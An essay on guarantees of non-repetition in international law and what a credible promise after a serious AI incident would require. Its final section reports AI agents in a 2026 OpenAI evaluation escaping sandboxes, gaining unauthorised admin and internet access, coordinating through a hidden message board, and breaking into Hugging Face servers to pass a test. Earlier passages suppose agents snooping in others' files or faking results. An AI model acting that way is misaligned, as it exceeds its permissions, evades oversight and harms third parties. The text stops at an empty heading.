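# What a credible guarantee that an AI failure will not recur would require

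## Guarantees of non-repetition in law, and what an AI company would be promising

A guarantee of non-repetition is a commitment, backed by measures others can check, that reduces the chance of a wrong or failure happening again. The term comes from international law, under which a State that has tortured prisoners or made its opponents disappear should compensate the survivors and also change whatever made the abuse possible, in a way that outsiders can confirm. UN documents use "non-repetition" and "non-recurrence" for the same idea.

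An AI company faces a similar demand after a serious incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, or acted outside the limits set for it. The company can easily announce that the problem is fixed, but outsiders have to decide how much to trust the announcement, and they usually cannot see inside the company. International lawyers have long worked on this problem with promises made by governments.

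### Where the idea comes from

*The Law of 'Never Again'* (Davidovic, 2021) traces guarantees of non-repetition to 1707, when creditors had the Russian ambassador in London, Andrey Matveyev, arrested and jailed for debt. English law at the time did not protect foreigners from this, so Parliament passed the Diplomatic Privileges Act the next year to prevent it from happening to another ambassador. Such concrete measures were unusual. Davidovic found that injured States mostly asked only for a moral commitment. After Russian warships fired on British fishing boats at Dogger Bank in 1904, for example, Britain demanded "security against the recurrence of such intolerable incidents" but did not specify what form it should take.

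Human rights lawyers later extended the idea from disputes between governments to people whose rights governments had violated. The term first appeared in a UN report in 1993, in the jurist Theo van Boven's study of remedies for victims of gross human rights violations. *A New Frame?*, by Brianne McGonigle Leyh, lists the study's five measures: civilian control of the armed forces, narrower powers for military tribunals, independent judges, protection for lawyers and human rights workers, and human rights training, above all for soldiers and police. Van Boven probably took the concept from work then under way at the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law.

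The commission finished that work in 2001, as the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. Under article 30, a State that has broken an international obligation must stop if the breach is continuing, and must also "offer appropriate assurances and guarantees of non-repetition, if circumstances so require". In its commentary, published in the United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition*, the commission described these measures as rather exceptional and said it had kept the wording flexible because some States had made abusive or excessive demands in the past. States usually seek a guarantee when they have reason to believe that restoring the earlier situation will not protect them, so a clerical slip would not normally call for one.

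Four years later came the text that victims' lawyers cite most for the content of the promise, the UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), which the Assembly adopted in December 2005. Principle 23 sets out eight kinds of measure:

- effective civilian control of military and security forces;
- fair civilian and military proceedings;
- a more independent judiciary;
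- protection for lawyers, doctors, journalists and human rights defenders;
- human rights education, with training for police and soldiers;
- observance of codes of conduct by public servants and "economic enterprises";
- ways of monitoring, preventing and resolving social conflicts;
- reform of laws that contributed to the violations or allowed them.

Only two words in the list refer to companies. The Assembly noted in the preamble that the principles create no new legal obligations and only identify ways of carrying out existing ones.

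The commission put the guarantee next to the duty to stop, while the Assembly made it a fifth form of reparation, after restitution, compensation, rehabilitation and satisfaction (acts that acknowledge the wrong, such as a public apology). McGonigle Leyh thinks, with good reason, that the guarantee fits awkwardly under reparation. Reparation is meant to return victims to their position before the violation, whereas a guarantee concerns society as a whole and the future. Restoring the earlier situation would also restore the conditions that produced the harm.

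### What a guarantee adds to an apology and a cheque

Suppose fumes from a smelter drift across a border and kill a farmer's crops. The owner damps down the furnace and the harm stops, which lawyers call cessation. The owner pays for the lost harvest, which is compensation. The owner then sends a letter that admits the facts, apologises, and ends with "this will not happen again". Those last words are an assurance, a statement that a failure will not recur, without any measures to prevent it.

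The farmer now has a cheque, a letter and a promise, but still lives downwind of the same furnace and chimney. A guarantee begins when the owner fits equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke, limits production on days when the wind blows towards the border, and lets an inspector chosen by the farmer read the gauges. Any of these could fail, but the farmer can check whether they exist and work before the next crop dies.

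The smelter example is partly based on the Trail Smelter arbitration, which concerned fumes from a Canadian plant. Besides addressing damages, the tribunal specified measures for the plant, some of them meant to "prevent future significant fumigations in the United States". The United Nations commentary on article 30 includes the case as an example of a demand for specific conduct. The commission also made the distinction described above, that assurances are normally verbal, while guarantees involve something more, such as preventive measures. President Lyndon Johnson had said that "Expressions of regret and compensation are no substitute for adequate protection" after repeated demonstrations against the US embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965.

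The categories overlap. If the smelter's owner has to pay more for each ruined harvest than filtering equipment would cost, compensation alone may lead the owner to install it. Repealing a bad law can both acknowledge a wrong and prevent another. Is there a fixed list of measures that count as a guarantee?

### A function, and four questions

Pablo de Greiff (2015), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the promotion of truth, justice, reparation*, argued that there is no general policy of non-repetition that a government could adopt ready-made. De Greiff was then the UN's independent expert on transitional justice, the field concerned with how societies deal with a legacy of large-scale abuse. In his account, criminal trials, truth commissions and reparations programmes are measures a government can set up, while a guarantee of non-repetition is a function that many different measures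 can serve. Trials may help by deterring abuse, truth commissions by disclosing what happened and recommending reforms, and reparations by making it easier for victims to claim their rights in future. A government therefore has to look at the violations it wants to prevent and choose measures to suit.

A checklist is much less useful than it looks, because someone can carry out a measure on it without preventing the harm from recurring. A government can train its police in human rights, as principle 23 recommends, and still keep the secret detention centres where the torture took place. The smelter's owner can build a taller chimney and send the fumes to the next valley.

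Trials, truth commissions and reparations programmes took shape in countries emerging from authoritarian rule, which had working courts and ministries. De Greiff criticised his own field for then moving these measures, with "virtually no functional analysis", to countries emerging from war, which often had neither. Anyone who applies them to technology companies risks making the same mistake.

What does travel is a set of four questions, which de Greiff thought the existing texts had left unclear. What does the guarantor offer? Against what? To whom? And who has to deliver? He gave provisional answers:

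- The offer is a combination of deliberate and varied measures that make a recurrence less likely. He did not ask for certainty.
- The guarantee is directed against gross violations of human rights and serious violations of the laws of war, and not against isolated ones.
- The beneficiary is the whole society that suffered the abuse, including people who were never themselves victims.
- State institutions carry most of the duty, though the full range of measures will involve many others.

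He also wanted governments to treat non-repetition as ordinary policy, with plans, budgets and monitoring. If a smelter's owner promises cleaner air but sets aside no money for filters, the farmer has reason to doubt the promise.

### How the idea reaches companies

None of this law binds a company directly. The International Law Commission (2001) limited its articles to the responsibility of States and left aside that of "other entities". The link to companies comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which cover businesses of every size and sector. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011.

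Under Principle 25, States must take appropriate steps to give people harmed by business-related human rights abuses access to an effective remedy. According to the commentary to that principle, a remedy may include apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, fines, and the prevention of harm through "injunctions or guarantees of non-repetition". Under Principle 22, a business that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide for a remedy or cooperate in one. Together, the two principles mean that a victim can reasonably ask a company for a guarantee of non-repetition, and a State can arrange for a court or regulator to order one.

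The Guiding Principles are a modest basis for a guarantee, because they create no new obligations in international law and apply only to harm to human rights. An AI system that wipes a competitor's test servers has caused a serious incident but may not have infringed anyone's human rights. For many AI incidents, then, the law of guarantees offers a way to think about the promise, but any legal force must come from elsewhere.

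### The four questions for an AI company

A *model* is the core of a modern AI system, a very large collection of numbers that turn an input, such as a written request, into an output. A *training run* is the long computation that sets those numbers by repeatedly adjusting them in response to examples or attempts at tasks. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at one point in a training run, which the company can test, release or return to. An *agent* is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through a task in many steps with little supervision. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A *sandbox* is a closed-off computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

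Suppose an AI company's agent escapes its sandbox during an evaluation and damages another organisation's computers. The company switches the agent off, apologises, pays for the repairs and says it has fixed the flaw. What would make that statement a guarantee?

No one can honestly promise that an AI agent will never escape again, so such a promise gives less assurance than it seems to. The International Court of Justice noted in the LaGrand case of 2001 that even a State at fault may be unable to give a firm guarantee. The company can offer measures that make another escape less likely, such as a rebuilt sandbox, tighter limits on which tools the agent can reach, or a change in training. It can also offer evidence that these measures work, such as a test that repeats the conditions of the escape.

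Lawyers distinguish between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. Davidovic writes that older diplomatic practice imposed a duty of result, which was met as long as the event did not happen again. People relying on a bare promise of result can only wait and see whether it is kept. Human rights law adds duties of conduct, which in McGonigle Leyh's account require a State to address specific risk factors for violence. People can start checking right away whether a promise about conduct is being kept. An AI company would need to make both kinds of promise, because it could faithfully carry out every measure it listed and still have chosen the wrong ones.

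A useful guarantee would name a class of failure, such as agents acting on machines outside the environment their operators assigned to them. A promise that one agent will not use a particular loophole again is easy to keep but protects hardly anyone, while no company could keep a promise that its systems will not cause harm. The company has to define how broad the class is in advance, or it will be free to describe the next incident as something new.

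De Greiff's reasoning implies that the company has to make its promise to the public, not only to the organisation whose computers the agent damaged. The next victim will probably be somebody else, who has no contract with the company and doesn't know the agent exists. A private settlement with the first victim, however generous, does nothing for anyone else.

Preventing a recurrence would fall mainly to the company that trained the model, which controls the training run and decides what to release. But it may not control everything that matters. Another business may have built the agent around the model, a third may run the computers, and if the company has published the model's weights, anyone can alter their own copy. In a serious guarantee, the company would specify who does what and which parts it cannot control.

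### Where the analogy is weak

The UN texts deal with torture, disappearance and massacre. De Greiff explicitly excluded isolated violations from his framework, because the abuses he had in mind presuppose a systemic misuse of power that is patterned and organised to some degree. Somebody ordered those abuses, whereas in an AI incident nobody may have wanted the result, and the engineers may not have expected it any more than the victim did. It can therefore seem a category mistake, and perhaps a little tasteless, to ask a software company for the kind of promise that the law requires of a former dictatorship.

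The law has never limited guarantees of non-repetition to deliberate wrongs. Under article 2 of the International Law Commission's articles, a State commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation. The conduct can be a failure to act, and intent is not a general requirement, though a particular rule may add one. A smelter owner whose fumes poison crops does not want that harm, just as an AI company does not want its system to fail. The commentary to principle 22 of the United Nations principles on business addresses unintended harm by companies explicitly. It begins with a firm that has the best policies and practices but still causes harm it "has not foreseen or been able to prevent". That firm is still expected to take an active part in the remedy.

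De Greiff cared about systemic abuse because a pattern with an organisation behind it tends to recur unless somebody changes the organisation. AI failures often have persistent causes too, even when nobody intends harm. Thousands of copies of one model can run at once with the same flaw, and the same training methods may well reproduce it in the next model. Failures also depend on human decisions about how much access to give the agent, how carefully to build the sandbox and how long to test before release. An unintended failure with a persistent cause therefore needs a guarantee as much as an intended one does.

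The difference in intent still changes which measures are likely to work. Prosecuting an officer may deter other officers. Penalties can make an AI company more careful, but its engineers cannot remove a flaw they have not found. A guarantee about an AI failure therefore has to rely more on finding the cause. Human rights law also leans toward addressing causes. In *International legal standards underpinning the pillars of transitional justice* (2023), Fabián Salvioli, who succeeded de Greiff in the UN post, wrote that every part of transitional justice should aim at the root causes of serious violations.

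Davidovic reports that most scholars who have written about guarantees of non-repetition know they lack empirical evidence that the recommended measures prevent recurrence. A country cannot repeat its transition without the new constitution to see whether the army would have committed abuses again. An AI company that has kept the checkpoint and the records can often come close to such a test by running the same model in the same situation a few hundred times, with and without the fix.

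## How courts and truth commissions tried to make the promise checkable

Because it is hard to show that a reform prevented anything, courts and truth commissions have mostly checked whether a government did what it promised. Over about forty years they became fairly good at this, but they learned much less about whether the measures worked.

### A court accepts a programme

In January 1982 police in Arizona arrested two brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, after an attempted bank robbery in which the bank manager died. The brothers had lived in the United States since early childhood but were German citizens. Under article 36 of the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, the authorities had to tell them without delay that they could ask the German consulate for help. The authorities did not do so, and in 1984 a court sentenced both men to death.

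German officials learned of the case only in 1992, according to *From LaGrand and Avena to Medellin* (Simma and Hoppe, 2005). (Bruno Simma was one of Germany's lawyers in the case.) By the time the brothers knew of their right, US federal courts would not hear a complaint about it. Under a rule called procedural default, defendants generally cannot raise a point in federal court that they did not raise in state court. The LaGrands had not raised it in state court because nobody had told them about the right.

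Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999. On 2 March Germany took the case to the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between States. Within a day the judges ordered the United States to do everything it could to keep Walter alive until they ruled. Arizona executed him on 3 March anyway. Germany continued the case, now largely to protect other Germans whom American police might arrest.

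The International Court of Justice's judgment in *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001) deals separately with three things Germany wanted for the future: a general assurance that the United States would not repeat its unlawful acts, American law and practice that made the right effective, and American courts that could review convictions where officials had ignored the right, above all in death penalty cases.

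US lawyers objected that the court had never ordered such an assurance before, and that their country could not promise never to miss a notification again. They pointed instead to the State Department's existing work. The department had published a booklet on the rules in January 1998 and distributed more than 60,000 copies, along with more than 400,000 pocket cards for arresting officers. It was also running training at every level of government and had set up a permanent compliance office. Germany's lawyers replied that "apologies or the distribution of leaflets" could not remedy violations that ended in executions. They produced a list of Germans who said that, since the start of 1998, police had detained them without mentioning the consulate. The United States called the list misleading and inaccurate.

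The judges agreed with Germany that an apology was not enough. They also agreed with the United States that no State could guarantee a perfect record, and noted that Germany had not asked for one. The American lawyers had described the programme to show that an order was unnecessary. The judges treated that description as a promise, reasoning that a State that keeps telling a court about the substantial efforts it is making commits itself to follow through on them. They held unanimously that this commitment met Germany's request for a general assurance.

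They added that if American officials again failed to inform a German who then received a severe penalty, the United States would have to allow "review and reconsideration" of the conviction and sentence, by whatever means it chose.

The ruling let anyone check whether the booklet existed, how many cards the State Department had printed and whether the new office had staff. But the judges set no target for the share of arrested foreigners whom police should inform, asked for no reports and set no date for a review. The United States had promised to carry out a programme, but not that fewer foreigners would go uninformed.

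Sullivan (2002), in *Changing the Premise of International Legal Remedies*, attacked the decision the following year. He mainly argued that the judges had turned a diplomatic tool into a court remedy without a proper legal basis. He also objected that they had given no guidance on when to use it, and that nobody had evidence that it worked. The legal objection has held up less well than the practical ones, since courts and lawyers have gone on using guarantees of non-repetition.

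The judges in the LaGrand case could have asked for monitoring like that in the Trail Smelter arbitration, which Sullivan also describes. That tribunal made the Canadian company maintain equipment that measured sulphur dioxide in the area where the Americans had complained of pollution. Both governments received the readings every month, and if the levels rose above the tribunal's limits, the United States could claim compensation again. The readings measured the harm itself, or something very close to it. An equivalent in LaGrand would have been to sample arrest files regularly from, say, fifty counties and count how many foreign detainees had heard about their consulate and how soon.

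### The same promise, accepted twice

The programme faced a test of sorts two years later, when Mexico sued the United States over more than fifty of its citizens on death row. The judges found that American authorities had failed to inform 51 of them of their rights. Those failures were mostly weak evidence about the booklets and cards, because many of the arrests came before them. Mexico argued more tellingly that the programme had "proven ineffective", and said that in the first half of 2003 alone it had identified at least a hundred Mexicans whom police had arrested for serious felonies and not informed in time. The United States answered that its efforts were continuing and producing tangible results.

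In *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals (Mexico v. United States of America)* (2004), the International Court of Justice called it "a matter of concern" that a substantial number of failures remained after *LaGrand*. The court also said it had no evidence properly before it of a general pattern, and it credited the United States with considerable good-faith efforts. It then quoted its passage from *LaGrand* and held, again unanimously, that the same commitment met Mexico's request.

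So the court never tested the accepted measures by their results. Its caution about Mexico's figure is understandable, because a hundred failures mean little without the number of arrests. If police had arrested two hundred Mexicans for serious felonies in those six months, the programme was failing badly, but if they had arrested ten thousand, it was mostly working. Nobody had the number of arrests, and the judges did not ask the United States to collect it. The United States held nearly all the information about whether it was keeping its promise, while Mexico, which had to prove a pattern of failure, could find out only about cases that happened to reach its consulates.

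An AI company could easily end up with a guarantee of this kind. It could accurately report how many engineers had taken a course on sandbox security and how many pages its new policy had. An outsider would learn more from how many times agents had tried to leave their sandboxes, how many times they had succeeded, and how many runs had given them the chance.

The fallback worked less well than the leaflets, though it succeeded at least once. Osvaldo Torres, one of three Mexicans whose cases the judges had singled out, escaped execution in 2004 when Oklahoma's governor commuted his sentence. The most important test was the case of José Medellín, another of the men covered by the Avena judgment, whom Texas planned to execute. In 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to the judgment. Around the same time, as Simma and Hoppe recount, the United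 States left the arrangement under which other countries could take it to the International Court of Justice over disputes of this kind. After that, Mexico and Germany could no longer bring new cases like the ones they had won.

In Medellín v. Texas, in March 2008, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Avena judgment bound the United States internationally, but that state courts did not have to apply it unless Congress passed a law requiring it. The president could not order them to apply it on his own. Congress had passed no such law by August, when Texas executed Medellín. In January 2009, the International Court of Justice found that the execution had breached its order of the previous summer, but it declined Mexico's request for a new guarantee of non-repetition.

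The federal government had made a promise that county police forces, state prosecutors and state courts would have to keep. However sincere the promise, the federal government did not control them. An AI company has the same problem when other businesses build agents on its model.

### From four recommendations to hundreds

A truth commission is a temporary official body that investigates past abuses and recommends reforms. Unlike a court, it usually cannot order a government to do anything, but it can publish its recommendations so that journalists and victims can check whether the government follows them.

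Argentina's commission on the disappeared began the practice of making recommendations in September 1984. Its report, *Nunca Más* ("Never Again"), became a bestseller, and prosecutors used it against members of the military junta. Adriana Rudling notes in *Can Colombia be a model for the post truth commission period?* that recommendations were not strictly part of the commission's job, but the commissioners added four, mainly about reparations and criminal prosecutions. They said one aim was to avoid a repetition. Later governments expected recommendations and required them in commissions' mandates.

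Truth commissions' lists of recommendations grew longer. Argentina's recommendations filled one page, while those of Peru's commission in 2003 took up more than a hundred, according to *Truth Commission Recommendations and Beyond*. Peru's list was longer for decent reasons, since its commissioners were dealing with an internal war rather than a single military government, and victims' groups had learned to ask for more. But any citizen could remember Argentina's four demands and tell whether the government had met them, while a country needs someone assigned to keep track of a hundred pages.

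El Salvador tried to solve the problem by making the recommendations compulsory. When the government and the FMLN guerrillas ended their twelve-year war in 1992, they agreed in advance to carry out whatever a truth commission recommended. The UN Secretary-General appointed three foreigners to it, so that neither side could claim the members belonged to the other. One of them, Thomas Buergenthal, later sat as a judge in both LaGrand and Avena. The commissioners had six months, received more than 22,000 complaints, and delivered their report, *From Madness to Hope*, on 15 March 1993.

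The UN also had an observer mission in El Salvador, ONUSAL, to check what happened next. In a letter printed at the front of the Commission on the Truth for El Salvador's *From Madness to Hope* (1993), the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, told the Security Council that the recommendations were binding on both sides. He had asked the president and the FMLN's leader to give ONUSAL a timetable of the measures they intended to take. ONUSAL was also asking the Salvadoran commission that supervised the peace agreements what steps it would take. On paper, this arrangement was much stronger than the one in LaGrand, with a fixed list of recommendations, a legal duty to carry them out, dates, and an outside body to check compliance.

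By the time he wrote the letter, the parliament had already passed a general amnesty. The Peace Accords Matrix's year-by-year record, *Truth or Reconciliation Mechanism*, places the vote a week after the report came out. The army high command and the president of the Supreme Court had rejected the commission's conclusions. In April the government agreed to remove fifteen senior officers, though the United States had also been pressing for that and had given the president a week to do it. In 1994 the parliament passed some, but not all, of the constitutional reforms the commission wanted. Death squads, which mostly attacked former guerrillas and people connected with them, became more active again after the amnesty. In the years that followed, no court held anyone responsible for the crimes in the report. El Salvador's Supreme Court struck down the amnesty in 2016.

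The recommendations' binding status and the UN's presence had a limited effect. UN officials said publicly which recommendations the government was neglecting, but could not make it act. El Salvador's experience suggests that verification makes breaking a promise more embarrassing, which is enough for some reforms but far too little for those that threaten the people in charge.

### Counting what governments did

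For a long time nobody knew whether El Salvador was typical. In 2011 Priscilla Hayner, a leading expert on truth commissions, wrote of "the weak record of implementation" of their recommendations. Most people in the field agreed, but she based her judgment on a selection of 25 commissions around the world, and nobody had yet systematically counted how many recommendations were implemented.

Beyond Words, a research project led from Norway, then built a database of 960 recommendations from 13 Latin American truth commissions set up between 1983 and 2012. Selvik, Rudling and colleagues describe it in *The implementation of truth commission recommendations*. The researchers numbered each recommendation, copied it word for word from the commission's report and translated it. They sorted the recommendations into seven categories (institutional reform, legal reform, constitutional reform, criminal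 prosecution, reparations, non-repetition measures and follow-up measures) and an eighth for everything else. They separately recorded what had happened to each recommendation since.

A single recommendation often asked for several things. A commission might, for instance, tell a government in one sentence to search for the disappeared, pay their families and change the criminal code. If the government only paid the families, it was unclear how a researcher should record the result. *Case Studies of Implementation* (2022) explains that the project therefore split such recommendations into "action items". This produced 1,512 items, about 50% more than the number of recommendations. Anyone who wants to check an AI company's promises will need to do the same, because a company that says it has "strengthened its sandbox and improved monitoring" has made at least two claims, and perhaps only one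 is true.

Governments implemented more of the recommendations than almost anyone had expected. Rudling, who worked on the project, reports that they had acted at least partly on a majority of the recommendations, whatever their type. About three quarters of the recommendations were systemic, meaning they aimed to strengthen laws and institutions rather than repair the harm to particular victims. *A Cross-National Analysis of Implementation* (2022) argues that Hayner's conclusion was oversimplified, at least for Latin America, and that governments often do implement what truth commissions recommend.

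Their optimism is justified because they looked at every recommendation, including dull ones that earlier writers had ignored, and allowed enough time for slow reforms to show up. Judging by the amnesty in El Salvador alone would miss the laws and institutions that other governments changed with little publicity. But "at least partly" includes everything from a reform that lacks only its last clause to one that a ministry began and abandoned. And a government that passed a law after a commission recommended it may have been planning the law already.

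The project also compared recommendations with each other. *Examining Compliance with Domestic Human Rights Bodies*, an analysis of 11 of the commissions, uses a statistical method suited to outcomes that come in grades. It contains four findings that matter here:

- governments complied less when a commission made many recommendations;
- they were more likely to carry out legal reforms than other measures;
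- they were less likely to carry out measures that looked back at past abuses;
- the strength of civil society and the kind of transition the country had gone through made no significant difference.

Speed followed a similar pattern. *Explaining the Timeliness of Implementation of Truth Commission Recommendations*, which covers nearly 700 recommendations from ten commissions, shows that governments acted more slowly on measures directed at the past than on those directed at the future. They acted faster in richer countries and when the commission had started work immediately after the transition.

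The finding about long lists is plausible, since officials have limited time and a long list lets them do the easier items first. But the evidence is weaker than the hundreds of recommendations in the study suggest, because list length varies only between commissions, and there were only 11. Commissions that wrote long lists may also have worked in countries with worse problems and poorer governments, and with so few cases, statistical methods can adjust for those differences only to a limited extent.

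Governments also prefer legal reform because it is easier than the alternatives. A law has a date, a number and a text, so a government can pass it, point to it and move on. Prosecuting a general or opening military archives takes years and makes enemies. AI companies may well find it easier, too, to publish a new policy than to disclose who decided to run the evaluation that went wrong.

Rudling concludes from the project's case studies that a strong follow-up committee and wide publicity for the report improve the chances of implementation, because both give citizens' groups the means to hold the authorities to account. This conclusion rests on case histories rather than a statistical result, and it is a little hard to square with the finding that the strength of civil society made no difference. The two can both be true if campaigners need a specific list of recommendations and an official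 body to complain to before their strength has much effect. Colombia's commission had to draw up the mandate and rules of its own follow-up committee before it closed, which seems sensible because a commission cannot press for implementation after it closes.

De Greiff, whose four questions the previous section used, partly blamed the way governments had set up the commissions. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), his report to the UN Human Rights Council cited overly broad mandates, badly chosen commissioners and unreliable funding.

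### A court that keeps the file open

After its judgments in LaGrand and Avena, the International Court of Justice went on to other cases. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against Latin American and Caribbean States that accept its authority, instead supervises each of its orders until the government has carried it out. Its judgments usually end with a list of these orders, for instance to pay a family a certain sum, publish the judgment, investigate the killing and amend a law.

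The court's rules of procedure set out how it checks whether a government has carried out its orders. The government reports on what it has done. The victims, their lawyers and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which brings cases to the court, then comment on the report. The judges can ask other sources for information, commission expert opinions and call everyone to a hearing. They then issue a public decision on which orders the government has carried out fully, which partly and which are still pending. They close the case only when the government has carried out every order.

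The victims' right to reply is the most useful step. When a government in the Inter-American system claims to have trained its police, people who have dealt with those police can dispute that claim. In Avena, by contrast, Mexico had to bring a new lawsuit to dispute the American account of the programme.

The system has produced some changes. In 2001 the court ordered Chile to end the prior censorship under which it had banned the film *The Last Temptation of Christ*. Chile amended its constitution the same year, and the judges closed the case in 2003. Other cases have stayed open for decades. Also in 2001, the court ruled against Peru over Barrios Altos, where an army death squad had killed fifteen people at a party. More than twenty years later, the court was still supervising Peru's compliance with its duty to punish those responsible.

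Governments have generally paid compensation more readily than they have reformed laws or institutions, and they have been most reluctant to prosecute. A finance ministry can usually settle a payment by itself, but a reform needs a parliament, and a prosecution needs police, prosecutors and judges who may have their own reasons to delay. Payment is therefore a poor sign of how seriously a government takes the rest of the judgment. Compensation orders are also the easiest to supervise, since a receipt proves payment. It is harder to establish that a training course has changed how soldiers behave, and the court has sometimes had to settle for checking the syllabus and the attendance list.

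### Ninety-four calls and several scoreboards

Canada's experience shows that people can disagree about how much of a list has been completed even when the list is public and widely watched. In 2015 the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission reported on the residential schools, where the government and the churches had sent Indigenous children to separate them from their families and languages. The commission issued 94 Calls to Action, addressed to the federal government, the provinces, churches, universities, the media and others.

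Several organisations have tracked progress on the 94 calls to action. The federal government has said that more than 80% of the calls for which it is wholly or partly responsible are complete or well under way. The Yellowhead Institute, an Indigenous-led research centre in Toronto, counted 13 of the 94 as complete at the end of 2023, with none completed that year. The public broadcaster, CBC, runs a tracker that sorts the calls into four categories: not started, projects proposed, projects under way and complete.

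The two counts can differ without anyone lying. The government leaves out the calls addressed entirely to others, about a fifth of the list, and counts calls that are "well under way" together with those that are finished. Yellowhead includes all 94 calls and counts only finished ones as complete. A call can also stay "well under way" for ten years, because nobody has said when a project counts as stalled.

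It is easier to judge whether some calls are complete than others. Call 80 asked for a national day to honour the survivors of the schools, and Parliament created one in 2021, so that call is complete by any definition. Call 30 asked governments to commit to ending the overrepresentation of Indigenous people in custody within a decade, and to report on progress every year. A government could argue that it fulfilled Call 30 on the day it made the commitment. Meanwhile, the Indigenous share of people in federal prisons rose from about a quarter to about a third, although roughly one person in twenty in Canada is Indigenous.

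A company that publishes a list of corrective measures after an incident can avoid most of these arguments if it writes down beforehand what will count as finished, who will decide, and by what date. Instead of "Improve monitoring of agents", which is open to dispute, it could write "By 1 March, record every network connection that an agent makes during an evaluation, and let the outside auditor search the records."

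### Did the harm become less likely?

Even a perfect tracker of that kind would show only whether the government or company put the measure in place, not whether the measure made the harm less likely. For example, a State can print 400,000 cards that stay in officers' pockets, and an AI company can record every network connection its agents make without anyone reading the records.

A copy of the law, an inspection or an invoice can prove that a measure was adopted. Showing that it worked requires counting the harm before and after, knowing how many opportunities there were for harm, and having some idea of what would have happened without the measure. Counts can also mislead. When a country appoints a serious torture investigator, recorded cases may rise because victims have begun to report them, and an AI company that improves its monitoring will probably find more incidents the following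 month.

Almost everything in the Beyond Words database concerns whether governments adopted the recommendations, which is what the researchers set out to learn. Adoption matters because a measure that nobody adopts cannot have an effect. But the finding that governments acted on most recommendations does not show that torture or disappearances became rarer as a result.

Some researchers have tried to answer the second question by comparing many countries. A 2010 study by Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter found that truth commissions on their own were associated with worse human rights records afterwards. Countries that combined trials with amnesties did better, with or without a truth commission. But a government may set up a commission because it is too weak to put anyone on trial, and that weakness, rather than the commission, may explain the abuses that follow. It is hard to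 separate the two effects by comparing whole countries.

A 2016 book by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley addressed more directly which measures work. They and their colleagues studied torture in 16 countries over about thirty years, recording both what the law required and what the police did. The two often differed, and practice mattered more. Torture was less common where police actually told a detainee's family about the arrest and let the detainee see a lawyer and a doctor. Laws that required these steps without changing police behaviour did much less. These results are also correlations, and a government that wants to stop torture will probably do several things at once. Still, Carver and Handley could see the difference between law and practice only because they had measured both, which the judges in LaGrand and Avena never asked the United States to do.

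## What counts as the same failure happening again

Anyone who counts failures before and after a fix has to decide which later events to include. In the consular cases, American police failed to tell Mexicans about their consulate. This repeated the failure in LaGrand if that failure is described as a breach of article 36, but not if it is described as a breach of what the United States owed to Germans. Both descriptions are accurate, so a guarantee has to specify which one it uses. A later event is a recurrence only if it belongs to the class of events that the guarantee covers.

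### Five widths

Suppose an agent working for one customer of an AI company reads another customer's private files, because somebody set the wrong permissions on a shared folder. A later event could count as the same failure at any of five widths:

- The same flaw: the folder has the wrong permissions again.
- The same route: an agent reaches other customers' files through the shared storage, whatever defect lets it in.
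- The same behaviour: an agent goes through files that nobody gave it, by any route, even if it finds nothing private.
- The same cause: whatever led the agent to do this leads to another failure. If training rewarded finished tasks no matter how the agent finished them, the next failure might be a faked test result.
- The same kind of harm: a customer's private files reach a stranger, even if an employee emailed them by mistake.

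The list runs roughly from narrow to broad, but the broader definitions don't always include the narrower ones. The faked test result has the same cause as the snooping but does a different harm, while the employee's email does the same harm as the snooping for an unrelated reason. A company that announces "this has not happened again" could mean any of the five, and may be right about one and wrong about the rest.

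### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The following month, OpenAI published a technical report with a table of events timed to the minute, so readers can see what each fix stopped and what it didn't.

The agents worked in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access of their own. They could install software through a shared login to Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran inside its research network. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, and left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. The next day other agents came across notes like this and started writing their own. The shared login let all of them read and write files, so they didn't need a security flaw to do this. By 26 May some agents had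 also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, relying partly on what they had read in the notes.

Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to, but training and testing continued.

On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym used another flaw to make themselves administrators of the package service. ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

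It continued until the agents' activity overwhelmed the service late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an administrator account that no employee had authorised, and took the service offline. On 5 and 6 July they blocked the flaw behind the administrator access, removed the shared login from new runs and restricted the requests that agents could send. They also rebuilt the service, which cleared the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this was only a "side effect", because the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

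An agent reached the internet through the rebuilt service just after midnight UTC on 8 July, when the service had been online for just under 47 hours. That afternoon, agents also had a new message channel in the service, in a different form from the old one. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

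On 9 July, agents took over someone else's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. The next day, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for ways to pass their test.

Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about agents inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI's staff connected the two investigations on 20 July, and the company announced the next day that its models had been involved.

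### What the July fix stopped

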